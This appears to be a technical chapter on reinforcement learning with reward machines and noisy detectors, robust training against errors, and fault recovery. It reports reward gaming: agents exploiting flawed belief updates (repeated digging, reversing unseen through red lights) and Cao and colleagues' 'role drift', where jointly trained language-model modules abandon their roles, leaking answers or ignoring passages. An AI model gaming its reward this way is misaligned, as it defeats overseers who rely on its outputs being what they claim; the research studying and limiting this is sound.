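The policy receives the agent's position and the reward machine's state. Together they contain everything relevant to future rewards, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the task. Most methods for reward machines assume the detector is never wrong.

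### Why a false event does lasting damage

Ordinary sensor noise often matters for only one step. If the delivery robot misjudges its distance from the wall, the next camera image gives it a new estimate. A false coffee detection has a longer effect because the reward machine has no transition from "Has coffee" back to "Start". The agent goes to the office without coffee, and even perfect detections after that will not correct the reward machine's state. A missed detection is easier to recover from because the agent can wait at the coffee machine for another reading. If the detector detects coffee 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two readings both miss it only 1% of the time.

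False alarms also accumulate. If the detector raises one in 1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Over 500 steps, the longest episode that Parac and colleagues allow for the coffee task, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. Keeping it below 5% over 100 steps would require a detector that raises a false alarm in only about one step in 2,000. Only the steps before the agent gets coffee matter, because a false coffee alarm after that changes nothing.

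### What one detection is worth

Suppose an event occurs in 2% of steps. The detector reports it in 90% of those steps and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 steps there are then 200 events, 180 correct detections and 98 false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detection is real:

P(event | detection) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

The detector is right in almost 99% of steps, but about a third of its detections are false because the event is rare. When it reports nothing, the probability that it has missed an event is 0.2%.

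A threshold rule turns these probabilities back into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward machine accepts every detection, including the false ones. With a threshold of 0.7, it rejects every detection and never leaves its first state. No threshold can do better with this detector, because it produces only two probabilities.

The right threshold also depends on what the agent can do next. Suppose the delivery robot's detector reports a parcel in the gripper. If the robot drives off at once, its return is 8.1 with a parcel and 0 without one. It could instead spend one step weighing the gripper and, if the gripper is empty, another step grasping again. If both always work, its return is 7.29 if it already had the parcel and 6.56 if it did not. At a 65% probability that the parcel is there, driving off has an average return of 5.3, and weighing first has an average return of 7.0. At 99%,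 driving off is better, with 8.0 against 7.3. The two are equal at 89%. If weighing took longer, the robot should drive off at a lower probability. If the detector passes on only a label, the policy cannot make this comparison, because the detector has already applied a threshold that does not account for these returns.

A belief over machine states keeps the uncertainty in the record. If b(u) is the current probability of state u, the new probability of state v is

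b′(v) = Σᵤ b(u) × P(the events at this step take the machine from u to v)

If the initial belief in "Start" is 1, a coffee detection with a probability of 65% gives "Has coffee" a belief of 0.65. A subsequent office detection with a probability of 80% gives "Done" a belief of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the record would show the task as done.

### A hidden machine state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process with state (s, u), where s describes the surroundings and u is the true state of the reward machine. The agent may see all or part of s, but it never sees u.

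*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) proves that the choice of detector does not affect the best possible policy. The detector uses only the agent's own observations, so a policy that remembers all of them does not need it. If the agent sees the full state s, even access to the true labels would not change the best policy. However, a learner may never find that policy. In the experiments, agents that learned from raw history without using the reward machine made little progress on any task.

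Li and colleagues compare three ways to track the machine state for the policy. The simplest feeds the most likely labels into the reward machine, which is equivalent to thresholding each event's probability at 0.5. Independent belief updating applies the formula for b′ at every step. Direct prediction, which they call temporal dependency modelling, skips the event labels and uses a recurrent neural network to compute a belief over machine states from the history of observations and actions.

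They call a method consistent if, with some ideal detector, its belief would equal the true probability of each machine state given the agent's history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the whole state of its surroundings, because an ideal detector would then make no errors. When the agent sees only part of that state, only direct prediction is consistent.

A traffic-light task shows how labels fail. The agent has to drive through an intersection, collect a package and come back. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. If the light is green more often than red, the most likely label is always "did not run a red light", however often the agent reverses through. The agents trained with labels often learned to reverse through the intersection.

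### When the same mistake repeats

Independent updating has a different weakness, which comes from treating every detection as a new event. In a gold-mining task, an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs at a square that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. After one dig, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After k digs at the same square, independent updating gives

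1 − 0.7ᵏ

which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig at that square yields gold or none does. The trained agents exploited this by digging repeatedly in one place.

The next table shows the effect for the detector from the Bayes example when an agent stands still and the detector reports the event several times in a row. It assumes that the event is either present or absent throughout.

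| Detections in a row | Independent updating | Correct if the detector repeats its error | Correct if its errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 96% | 65% | 99.99% |

Independent updating is too confident if a reflection fools the detector every time, and too cautious if each reading has its own random error. It also handles contrary evidence badly. If a reading of "nothing there" follows a detection, the correct probability with independent errors falls to 16%, but independent updating leaves it at 65%. In a reward machine with no transitions back to earlier states, this rule can never lower the belief that the agent has made progress. The rule is right when each detection is of a separate event, as when the miner digs at a different square each time. The problem resembles common-cause errors among redundant modules, except that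 here a single detector repeats the same error over time.

On a small grid, the agent can correct for this by updating its belief only on the first dig at each square. In the 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues varied the size of the detector's errors. Agents using labels did well until an error pushed one worthless square past the threshold for gold, and then they failed. Updating on every dig as if it were independent evidence did poorly overall, and the version that allowed for repeated digs was much more robust. But the agent must recognise that it is in exactly the same place as before, which seldom happens with camera images.

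Direct prediction can learn such dependencies from data. Li and colleagues tested this in the traffic-light task, a kitchen-cleaning task and one where a robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour. For each task, they trained the detectors and the direct predictor on the same 2,000 episodes, labelled with the true events and machine states, and then trained policies. In all three tasks, the agent using direct prediction came close to one with perfect labels in both learning speed and final performance. In the mining task, they used fixed probabilities instead of trained networks, and the rule that counts only the first dig at each square represented direct prediction. The agent using this rule also came close to one with perfect labels, and it dug at several different squares before going to the depot.

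The other two methods did well in some environments and badly in others. In the kitchen task, each of the three chores has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, but the agent can't tell until it enters the kitchen. After ten steps outside, independent updating gives each chore a 98% chance of being done, and all three together about 95%. The true chance for all three is 1 in 27 if the chores are independent. Agents trained with independent updating often stayed in the foyer.

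So a belief can be worse than a label if the rule that produces the belief is wrong. Direct prediction avoids this problem, but it needs the true machine states for training, and for rare events there may be too little data. Its network also works for only one reward machine, whereas an event detector can serve many tasks. Li and colleagues found that the general-purpose model GPT-4o, without any extra training, detected events in the traffic-light task nearly as well as a network trained on the true labels.

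### Learning the machine from noisy detections

In the experiments so far, a person wrote the reward machine. Parac and colleagues developed Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from unreliable detections while it trains the policy. It starts with a machine that never leaves its first state, then repeats the following procedure.

The agent first converts each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. Two of the 108 squares have coffee, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there, so a detection has a 65% chance of being real, as in the example above. Each episode produces a noisy trace, which lists these probabilities step by step.

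To learn a machine, Prob-IRM turns each noisy trace into ten possible versions of what happened. An event with a probability of 0.65 appears in about 65% of such versions. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, ended in failure or was still unfinished, so every version has a correct outcome attached. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, then looks for the machine with the lowest score:

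score = size of the machine + penalties for the examples it gets wrong

The penalty for ignoring a sequence is larger if it turns up often in the samples, so the program can ignore a rare sequence that is probably a sensor error. Prob-IRM adjusts the penalties so that successes don't count for less just because they are rare early in training. It also adds examples generated from the previous machine, because a trained agent mostly takes one route and the program might otherwise drop the others.

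The policy network receives the agent's observation and its belief over machine states, which Prob-IRM calculates by independent updating. The reward at each step is the increase in the belief in "Done" minus the increase in the belief in "Failed". To speed up learning, the method adds a bonus for progress. It gives each machine state u a potential

Φ(u) = number of states − fewest transitions from u to "Done"

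and averages the potentials over the belief. The bonus is γ times the new average minus the old one. Suppose a four-state machine requires coffee first and the office at a later step. "Start" then has a potential of 2 and "Has coffee" a potential of 3. With γ = 0.99, a certain coffee detection earns a bonus of 0.97, and a detection with a probability of 65% earns 0.62. But in the machine tabulated at the start of this chapter, both states are one transition away from "Done", because coffee and office can occur together. They have the same potential, so fetching coffee earns no bonus. The bonus did speed up learning on the coffee task, perhaps because the learned machines lacked this shortcut.

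After each episode, Prob-IRM checks the machine against the known outcome. The error is −ln(p), where p is the final belief in the outcome that occurred. If the average error since the last change exceeds 0.6 (a typical p of about 55%), the method learns a new machine. It adopts the new machine only if the score improves, and it then trains a new policy from scratch. A minimum number of episodes must pass between changes. Methods designed for perfect detectors learn a new machine after a single contradiction, but with noisy detections they would keep changing the machine to fit sensor errors.

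### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks on the office grid and three in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball among moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. The sensor for the first required event had a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. On the task that requires coffee and mail, both sensors were noisy.

These percentages are the probability that a detection is real, not the share of steps in which the sensor is right, as *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) explains. With coffee on two of 108 squares, a confidence of 80% corresponds to a sensor that errs in about 0.5% of steps, but that sensor still has about a 38% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 steps.

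Two baselines started without a reward machine. ISA, an earlier method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, learns one but assumes that every detection is correct. Recurrent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a memory, does not use one.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at all noise levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never solved consistently |
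| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at all noise levels | Good without noise, even worse with it than on the coffee task | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good without noise, failed with it | Failed |
| Touch red, green, blue | Solved at all noise levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learned much more slowly |
| Touch red, then green, with blue at any time | Solved at all noise levels | Worse with noise | Solved, but more slowly |
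| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | Solved at all noise levels | Failed even without noise | Failed |

ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because Parac and colleagues gave it many contradictory examples at once and it ran out of time. On most tasks, Prob-IRM came close to a third baseline that had a correct handwritten machine from the start, although Prob-IRM usually took longer to learn.

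When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The episode ends once the combined belief in "Done" and "Failed" reaches 0.5. In the handwritten machine, the small probability of coffee and office at the same step moves some belief directly from "Start" to "Done" at every step, which can end the episode too early. Belief in "Done" grew more slowly in the learned machine. So a machine that describes the task correctly is not always the best one to use with a noisy detector.

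Parac and colleagues also compared the belief with thresholds on the coffee task, with all three sensors noisy at 80% confidence. A threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing, but a threshold of 0.7 worked well. They conclude that thresholds are brittle because setting one requires knowing the sensor's reliability. The 0.7 result also shows that labels can be good enough on this task. ISA uses labels too but did badly with only one noisy sensor, so most of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA here probably comes from its ability to ignore bad examples when it learns the machine, and less from the belief.

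At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If all five sensors have this confidence, a sampled version of a successful episode includes all five real detections 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, and false detections may spoil some of those versions. On the four-place task, learning the machine took an average of 27% of the total training time at 80% confidence and less than 2% at 90%. In the 2024 version, Parać and colleagues found that 75% was roughly the lowest usable confidence when all sensors were noisy, and that runs at 50% did not finish within a day.

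The learned machine can also leave out a necessary event. If the office has only one entrance and the coffee machine stands in it, every agent that reaches the office has passed the coffee machine. The smallest learned machine that fits the data then requires only that the agent reach the office. Prob-IRM might also switch back and forth forever between two imperfect machines. Parac and colleagues construct such a case, but each switch takes more new evidence than the one before, and by the hundredth switch the agent would need about 500 million further episodes.

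### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A probability is calibrated if events with a stated probability of 65% occur 65% of the time. Bayes' rule gives calibrated results only if its inputs are right, and these can change after training. If fog raises the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 5%, a detection has only a 27% chance of being real, but the agent still calculates 65%. The policy can also change how often the event occurs. An agent that wanders at random meets the event in 2% of steps, but a trained agent that heads straight for it may meet it in 10%. With the original 1% false-alarm rate, a detection is then real 91% of the time. Prob-IRM estimates event rates from how often each event occurs in the environment, so its probabilities may be too low for a skilled agent.

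A policy can learn to cope with some miscalibration. If a detection that the agent rates at 65% is real 90% of the time, both in training and in use, a policy trained on true rewards can learn to treat it as a 90% chance. Li and colleagues train their policies on true rewards, so their policies can learn this correction. Prob-IRM can rely on it less, because it calculates the reward itself from the agent's belief. An agent that raises its belief in "Done" by lingering near a faulty sensor earns reward for doing so, at least until the known outcomes lead the method to learn a new machine.

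The policy must also learn to use the belief, because a network trained only on inputs of 0 and 1 may not respond sensibly to 0.65. Li and colleagues and Parac and colleagues both give the policy the belief as an input from the start of training. For direct prediction, the 2022 paper shows that a perfectly trained network gives the correct probabilities, but only for the kinds of history the current policy produces. In two of their 2024 environments, Li and colleagues therefore kept training the detectors and the predictor on data from the policy as it improved, much as DAgger trains on the learner's own states. These remedies address errors that arise by chance, not errors an opponent chooses.

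Prob-IRM does not correct for repeated errors. In an example by Parac and colleagues, an agent stands at a coffee machine and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 after two more identical readings. They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but if the simulated sensors draw a new error at every step, as their model implies, the same mistake would seldom repeat. In one further test, they replaced these sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, and neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine reached the best possible performance. A classifier that sees only the agent's position will normally make the same mistake on every visit to a square. Repetition may explain only part of the loss, however, because the classifiers also made more varied errors than the simulated sensors. Recording whether each error recurs at the same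 square would help to separate the two causes.

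## Training a composed policy to tolerate noise and faults

A belief can give a policy a measure of how uncertain a detection is. Engineers can also introduce errors during training, so that the policy learns behaviour that still works when a module is wrong. The table sorts these errors by where they enter the agent.

| Where the error enters | Example in the delivery robot | Usual training method | Protects against |
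|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | The detector misreads a gap | An adversary alters what the policy sees | Worst case |
| Signal between modules | The route reaches the controller distorted | Random noise on the signal | Average case |
| Actions | The wheels turn faster than commanded | An adversary alters or replaces actions | Worst case |
| Body or surroundings | A wheel is worn or the floor is wet | Varied simulations, or a worst-case model | Average or worst case |

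Worst-case training maximises the smallest value of J(π, δ) over a permitted set of disturbances, as in the usual definition of robustness. Average-case training looks for

max over π of E[J(π, δ)], with δ drawn from a chosen distribution

Average-case and worst-case training can lead to different behaviour. The delivery robot's return is 8.1 through the short corridor, 6.56 by the long way round and −9 if it gets stuck. The corridor is therefore better on average if the chance of getting stuck is below 9%. Suppose the detector's noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm and all gap widths are equally common. The best average-case policy enters the corridor at readings above about 62.7 cm. If worst-case training covers errors of up to 6 cm, the robot enters only at readings of 66 cm or more.

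### Errors in observations

Zhang and colleagues defined the worst-case problem for observations in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action from the false state, but the world moves on from the true one. A robot that reads 61 cm in front of a 59 cm gap still gets stuck. The objective is

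max over π of min over ν of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with actions drawn from π(a|ν(s))

This problem is harder than an ordinary MDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that Zhang and colleagues gave no explicit algorithm for solving it. They also found that it may have no stationary optimal policy, meaning a fixed rule that depends only on the current observation and is best from every state. For example, if gaps of 59 and 61 cm can both be measured as 60 cm, no single response to that reading is best for both.

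The 2021 paper trains the agent and adversary alternately. While the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, because it sees the true state and gains whatever the agent loses. The agent then trains against the fixed adversary. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two methods that use simpler attacks. One alters observations to make the agent's worst action more likely. The other, from 2017, adds altered states to the stored experience from which a deep Q-network learns. The 2026 paper distinguishes these empirical defences from certification, which proves a minimum level of performance under a stated set of perturbations.

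In most of this work, B(s) contains all states within a small distance ε of the true one. This suits a measurement such as a gap width, but not a label, because changing "person" to "parcel" is not a small numerical change. The definition allows any set, so engineers could instead list the labels that a particular detector confuses. If they list too many, the observation gives almost no information about the true state, and the policy with the best worst-case performance has to choose actions almost without it.

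Module errors are also often linked over time, as when fog affects many readings in a row. Earlier methods for training agents to keep a safety cost below a limit had limited robustness to such linked perturbations. *TCRL* (2026), which addresses this problem, trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost instead of building an explicit attacker.

### Noise on the signal between modules

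*MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added noise to the signal between two learned modules. Its simulated robots consist of standard parts, such as legs or fingers. A boss network receives the state of the whole robot and sends each part's worker network a signal, which is a list of numbers. The worker combines this signal with readings from the part's joints to control the part's motors. Workers for identical parts share weights.

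Training has three phases. First, reinforcement learning trains a single network F as the expert. Second, boss B and worker W learn to imitate the expert with DAgger, while the training program adds noise η to the boss's signal. Third, the experimenters reuse the workers on a new robot or task and train again with reinforcement learning. For one worker, the loss in the second phase is the average over states and noise of

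(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²

where each component of η is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let e be the imitation error without noise, and D the change that the noise causes in the worker's output:

e = W(B(s)) − F(s)

D = W(B(s) + η) − W(B(s))

The noisy output differs from the expert's by e + D, so the loss is the average of

e² + D² + 2eD

The first term rewards imitation. The second, the invariance term, rewards a worker whose output changes little when its input is noisy. The third, the product term, is close to zero on average when the noise is small. In that case D is roughly Jη, where J (the Jacobian) is the matrix of the worker's sensitivities to each component of the signal. Since η averages zero and e does not depend on it, the product of e and Jη also averages zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 may be too large for this approximation, but Tjandrasuwita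 and colleagues measured the product term and found that it was always smaller than the sum of the other two and became much smaller as training went on.

With the same approximation, the invariance term is

σ²(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the g's are the worker's gains in independent directions of its input (the singular values of J). Every direction to which the worker responds adds to the loss, so training removes the responses that imitation does not need. In an example from the paper, five motors push a lever whose position is a single angle. The boss may send many numbers, but the worker needs to respond to only one combination of them. With σ = 1, a worker with a gain of 1 in five directions has an invariance term of 5. If four of those gains fall to 0.1, the term is 1.04. A worst-case version with noise of fixed length would depend only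 on the largest gain, which is 1 for both workers, so it would not favour the second one.

Measurements on a six-legged robot agreed with this account. After training without noise, most of the workers' gains were close to the largest one, whereas after training with noise, most were far below it. Errors in the directions that a worker ignores therefore hardly reach the motors. But an error in the direction that carries the lever's angle still moves the lever, because the worker cannot distinguish a wrong angle from the right one. The boss can also reduce the effect of noise by sending larger signals, unless their size is limited.

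The experiments test whether the workers can be reused on new robot bodies and tasks, not whether the controller tolerates faults in use. For example, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues moved workers from a six-legged to a twelve-legged centipede, and from a four-fingered claw to a five-fingered one. On the twelve-legged centipede and a ten-legged hybrid, MeMo needed about half as much training as the best alternative and performed better in the end. Workers trained with noise during reinforcement learning, instead of during imitation, did not speed up later training. All tests were in simulation, and Tjandrasuwita and colleagues leave hardware inconsistencies to future work. One could measure fault tolerance by corrupting the boss's signal in a finished controller and comparing the loss of return with that of a controller trained without noise.

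### Errors in actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two worst-case problems for actions. In the probabilistic version, an adversary with policy π̄ takes over with probability α, so the combined policy is

(1 − α)π(a|s) + απ̄(a|s)

In the noisy version, the adversary pulls every action towards its own choice ā, and the robot carries out

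(1 − α)a + αā

In both, the objective is

max over π of min over π̄ of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The probabilistic version resembles a sudden push, and the noisy version resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. Suppose α = 0.1, the delivery robot's controller commands a speed of 1 m/s, and the adversary commands a speed of 0. In the probabilistic version, the robot stops completely on one step in ten. In the noisy version, it always drives at 0.9 m/s.

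The probabilistic formula also describes a soft arbiter that gives a hostile module a weight of α. Training of this kind therefore prepares a module to share control with even the most harmful module possible, provided the arbiter never gives that other module a weight above α.

Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic version always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, while the optimal policy for the noisy version may need them. In the probabilistic version, the robot carries out either the agent's action or the adversary's, so the adversary gains nothing at that step from predicting the agent's choice. The result in the noisy version depends on both actions, so a predictable agent may be easier to exploit.

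In simulated robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues found that their methods improved performance even without disturbances, which they attribute to a regularising effect. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a competing method, tested the probabilistic version and found that it lacked robustness. Training against disturbed actions has received less attention than training against false observations. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) describes research on action attacks and defences as limited, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still describes action robustness as less explored.

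*RobustVLA* (2025) tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, under five kinds of action error. These include random noise, a constant offset and sudden jumps to extreme values, which correspond roughly to noise, bias and gross faults in a module.

### Changes in the body or surroundings

A worn wheel or a wet floor changes the probabilities of the next state. In the worst-case treatment, known as a robust MDP, the agent evaluates each state by the worst return it may get from there, as *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. In symbols,

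V(s) = max over a of min over δ of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a, δ)V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This formula allows a different worst condition in every state. A real parcel has the same weight throughout a delivery, but in this calculation it can be heavy wherever the robot brakes and light wherever a light load would be a disadvantage. The resulting policy may be more cautious than any real parcel requires.

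*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for problems small enough to store one value per state, repeated use of such a formula converges to the optimal worst-case policy. According to the 2024 evaluation of action perturbations, the method requires too much computation for large problems. Tessler and colleagues add that how to choose the set of possible conditions is often unclear. Their probabilistic version avoids this choice because α alone defines the set.

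The average-case alternative is to train in many simulations with different weights, frictions and other properties:

max over π of E[J(π, P)], with the transition probabilities P drawn from a chosen distribution

This requires only a simulator that can vary these properties, but a rare and dangerous condition has little influence on the average.

### Modules that learn to compensate for one another

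If a module makes the same error in training and in use, the other modules can learn to correct for it. Karkus, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning*, built robot systems whose vision, position tracking, planning and control modules are all neural networks, some of them containing standard algorithms. Separate training would make each module as accurate as possible at its own job. End-to-end training adjusts all their parameters θ₁, θ₂, … together for the performance of the whole:

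max over θ₁, θ₂, … of J(θ₁, θ₂, …)

This is an average-case objective, since J is the expected return in the training conditions.

Two small examples show how a less accurate module can improve the whole agent. In the first, a robot needs six moves to reach an apple without stepping in a puddle, but its planner looks only four moves ahead. With a perfectly accurate model of the world, the planner finds no safe route. End-to-end training produced a model that wrongly predicts that one move to the right carries the robot two squares. This error brings the apple within range, so the planner finds the safe route.

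In the second example, the robot must move one square right from A to B and then down. Each move fails 40% of the time, and the robot can't see whether it has moved. The planner assumes that the robot is in its most likely position. After one attempt to move right, this is B, so the planner sends the robot down. But in 40% of cases the robot is still in A, and moving down from there takes it into a puddle.

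End-to-end training raised the model's failure probability above 50%, although the true value is 40%. This error makes the overconfident planner cautious, so it repeats the move to the right. If the model's failure probability is 80%, for instance, A remains the most likely position after three attempts (0.8³ = 0.51) but not after four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). The true chance of still being in A after four attempts is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

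Karkus and colleagues also trained a larger system to navigate simulated mazes with furniture missing from its map, and report that compensation substantially improved performance. But such modules are hard to replace separately, as are skills tuned to each other's handovers. In the first example, a better planner would receive a model in which the robot jumps over squares.

### When a module abandons its job

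Joint training can also raise the score while a module stops doing what its designers intended. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this role drift in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*. They used reinforcement learning to train two pipelines of small Qwen language models, with rewards based only on the final answer.

In the first pipeline, one model receives a question and supporting passages and is supposed to split the question into simpler ones, which a much smaller model then answers in turn. The share of simpler questions that contained the final answer rose from 14% before training to 60% after, so the small model often only had to copy it. Accuracy on the task rose by 31 percentage points to 55%.

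In the second pipeline, a reader model is supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. Before training, the reader gave the answer implied by the new passage 86% of the time. After training, it did so 59% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 54% according to its text. A reader that ignores passages would score about 51%. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions improved after training.

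To limit drift, Cao and colleagues compare a module's predictions with and without the instructions that describe its job. For each possible next token v, the effect of these instructions is

u(v) = ln p(v | role instructions) − ln p(v | neutral instructions)

If the role instructions double a token's probability, u is 0.69. If they no longer make any difference, u is 0. The method, Role Anchor, subtracts a penalty from the reward when these effects change during training:

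max over θ of E[final reward] − λ × (average squared change in u)

It subtracts the average of u over the most likely tokens before comparing, because adding the same amount to every u doesn't change the module's predictions. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With Role Anchor, the share of simpler questions containing the answer stayed at 14%, but the first pipeline gained only 5.7 points of accuracy instead of 31. Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 points across three training runs; calculating the loss from the average accuracies gives 82%. They conclude that most of the apparent learning was drift, but the penalty may also have blocked some legitimate learning. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the strongest penalty suppressed drift at least as well as the penalty in the main experiment and gave higher accuracy,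 35% compared with about 30%.

With the penalty, the reader lost less accuracy, 38% compared with 45% without it, and followed replaced passages 87% of the time. But drift also gives some robustness, because a reader that answers from memory is unaffected when the retriever supplies a wrong passage. When Cao and colleagues supplied unrelated passages, the drifted reader still answered 19% of questions correctly, compared with 3% for the anchored one. A module that ignores its input has an error gain of zero, but it can't use correct information either. Whether drift is an improvement therefore depends on whether the retriever or the reader's memory fails more often, and updating the document collection would change which one does.

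Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that robots could have the same problem. A vision module trained together with a controller might come to output whatever coordinates make that controller succeed, instead of the objects' actual positions. This would be the same process as the helpful compensation in the puddle examples, but it becomes a problem when another module, or a person checking the system, relies on the coordinates being true.

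### Relearning after a fault

An agent whose training did not prepare it for a fault can continue learning after the fault occurs. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, examined how much of the old policy to keep. They trained a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm, introduced a fault, and let training continue, with 30 runs for each condition. They compared the standard algorithms PPO, which learns only from recent experience, and SAC, which reuses a large store of older experience. After the fault, each algorithm either kept or reset its network weights and either kept or discarded its stored experience.

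The four-legged robot's task is to run as fast as possible. The table gives average returns when the algorithms kept their old weights, using whichever of the two choices about stored experience gave better results.

| Fault in one leg | PPO, before relearning | PPO, after 300,000 steps | SAC, after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle almost locked | 1,200 | 2,139 | 2,569 |
| Lower leg broken off | 811 | 2,374 | 2,312 |
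| Hip movement restricted | 3,075 | 4,464 | 4,343 |
| Lower leg broken but attached | 6,167 | 5,464 | 5,842 |

The 300,000 steps correspond to about four hours of movement. PPO with new weights stayed below 670 for all four faults over the same period, so the old policy was a useful starting point. With the leg broken but attached, relearning at first made PPO's policy worse. After 30 million steps, or about 17 days, keeping the old weights made little difference for PPO. SAC learned faster. With the ankle almost locked, it reached in 1.2 days a return that took PPO about 10 days. SAC's stored experience helped when the leg still worked much as before, but hurt when the leg had become almost useless.

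A frozen shoulder sensor reversed the result for PPO. The sensor always reported the same angle, although the arm still worked. The arm's task is to move its gripper to a target, and returns closer to zero are better. After 30,000 steps, PPO had a return of −47.5 with its old weights and about −24 with new ones. The old policy had learned to rely on the sensor, and PPO's nearly deterministic behaviour may have given it too little varied experience to unlearn this. SAC, which explores more, reached about −23 to −25 whether or not it kept its weights. When an elbow joint overshot its commands instead, PPO's old policy had a return of −2.0 before any relearning.

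So the best choice depends on whether the fault affects the agent's body or its information about that body, and the agent may not know which. Schoepp and colleagues also assume that something has already detected the fault.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, developed a method that needs no separate fault detector. Their simulated arm learns several types of goal, such as pushing or stacking cubes, and regularly tests its own success at each type. Its learning progress on a type is

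LP = success rate in the latest tests − success rate in the tests before them

With N types of goal, the agent practises type i with probability

ε/N + (1 − ε)|LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

where ε is the share of practice that it distributes evenly. Because the formula ignores the sign of LP, a sudden drop in success attracts practice just as an improvement does. In an invented case with four types and ε = 0.2, suppose a fault lowers success on one type by 0.4 while the others change by 0.02. The affected type then gets 75% of the practice.

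Colas and colleagues let the arm learn four types of goal and then shifted the perceived position of one cube, which affected only the type that required pushing that cube. Over ten runs, CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for an agent that chose types at random. The paper calls these types "modules", but a single network learns them all, so the experiment doesn't show how to retrain one network in a composed agent. The formula also works poorly if practice brings no improvement at first. Both sets of tests soon have the same low success rate, so the learning progress is zero and the agent stops giving the affected type extra practice.

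### What tolerance costs

Robust training often lowers performance when there is no noise or fault. The delivery robot trained against errors of up to 6 cm goes the long way round every gap between 60 and 66 cm, even when the reading is exact, and loses 1.54 of return each time. Tessler and colleagues found that robust training improved performance even without disturbances, so this loss is not inevitable, at least when ordinary training has left room for improvement.

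A policy becomes over-cautious when the training adversary does more harm than real errors do. Suppose the short route passes a staircase at its second step, and a fall gives a return of −9. An adversary that controls one step in ten would send the robot down the stairs whenever it controlled that step. If we ignore the adversary's other options, the short route then averages 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 9 = 6.39, less than the 6.56 for the long route, so the robot learns to avoid the stairs. If the real controller errs in random directions and causes a fall only once in 1,000 deliveries, the short route would average 8.08, about 1.5 more per delivery than the long route the robot has learned to take.

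A policy may also fail under disturbances unlike those in training. The benchmark paper *RoboPRO* (2026) cites studies in which changes in lighting, texture or camera position greatly reduced the success of learned robot policies, though some changes did more harm than others. In RoboHiMan, training one policy on single skills under altered conditions helped it very little when it had to combine those skills.

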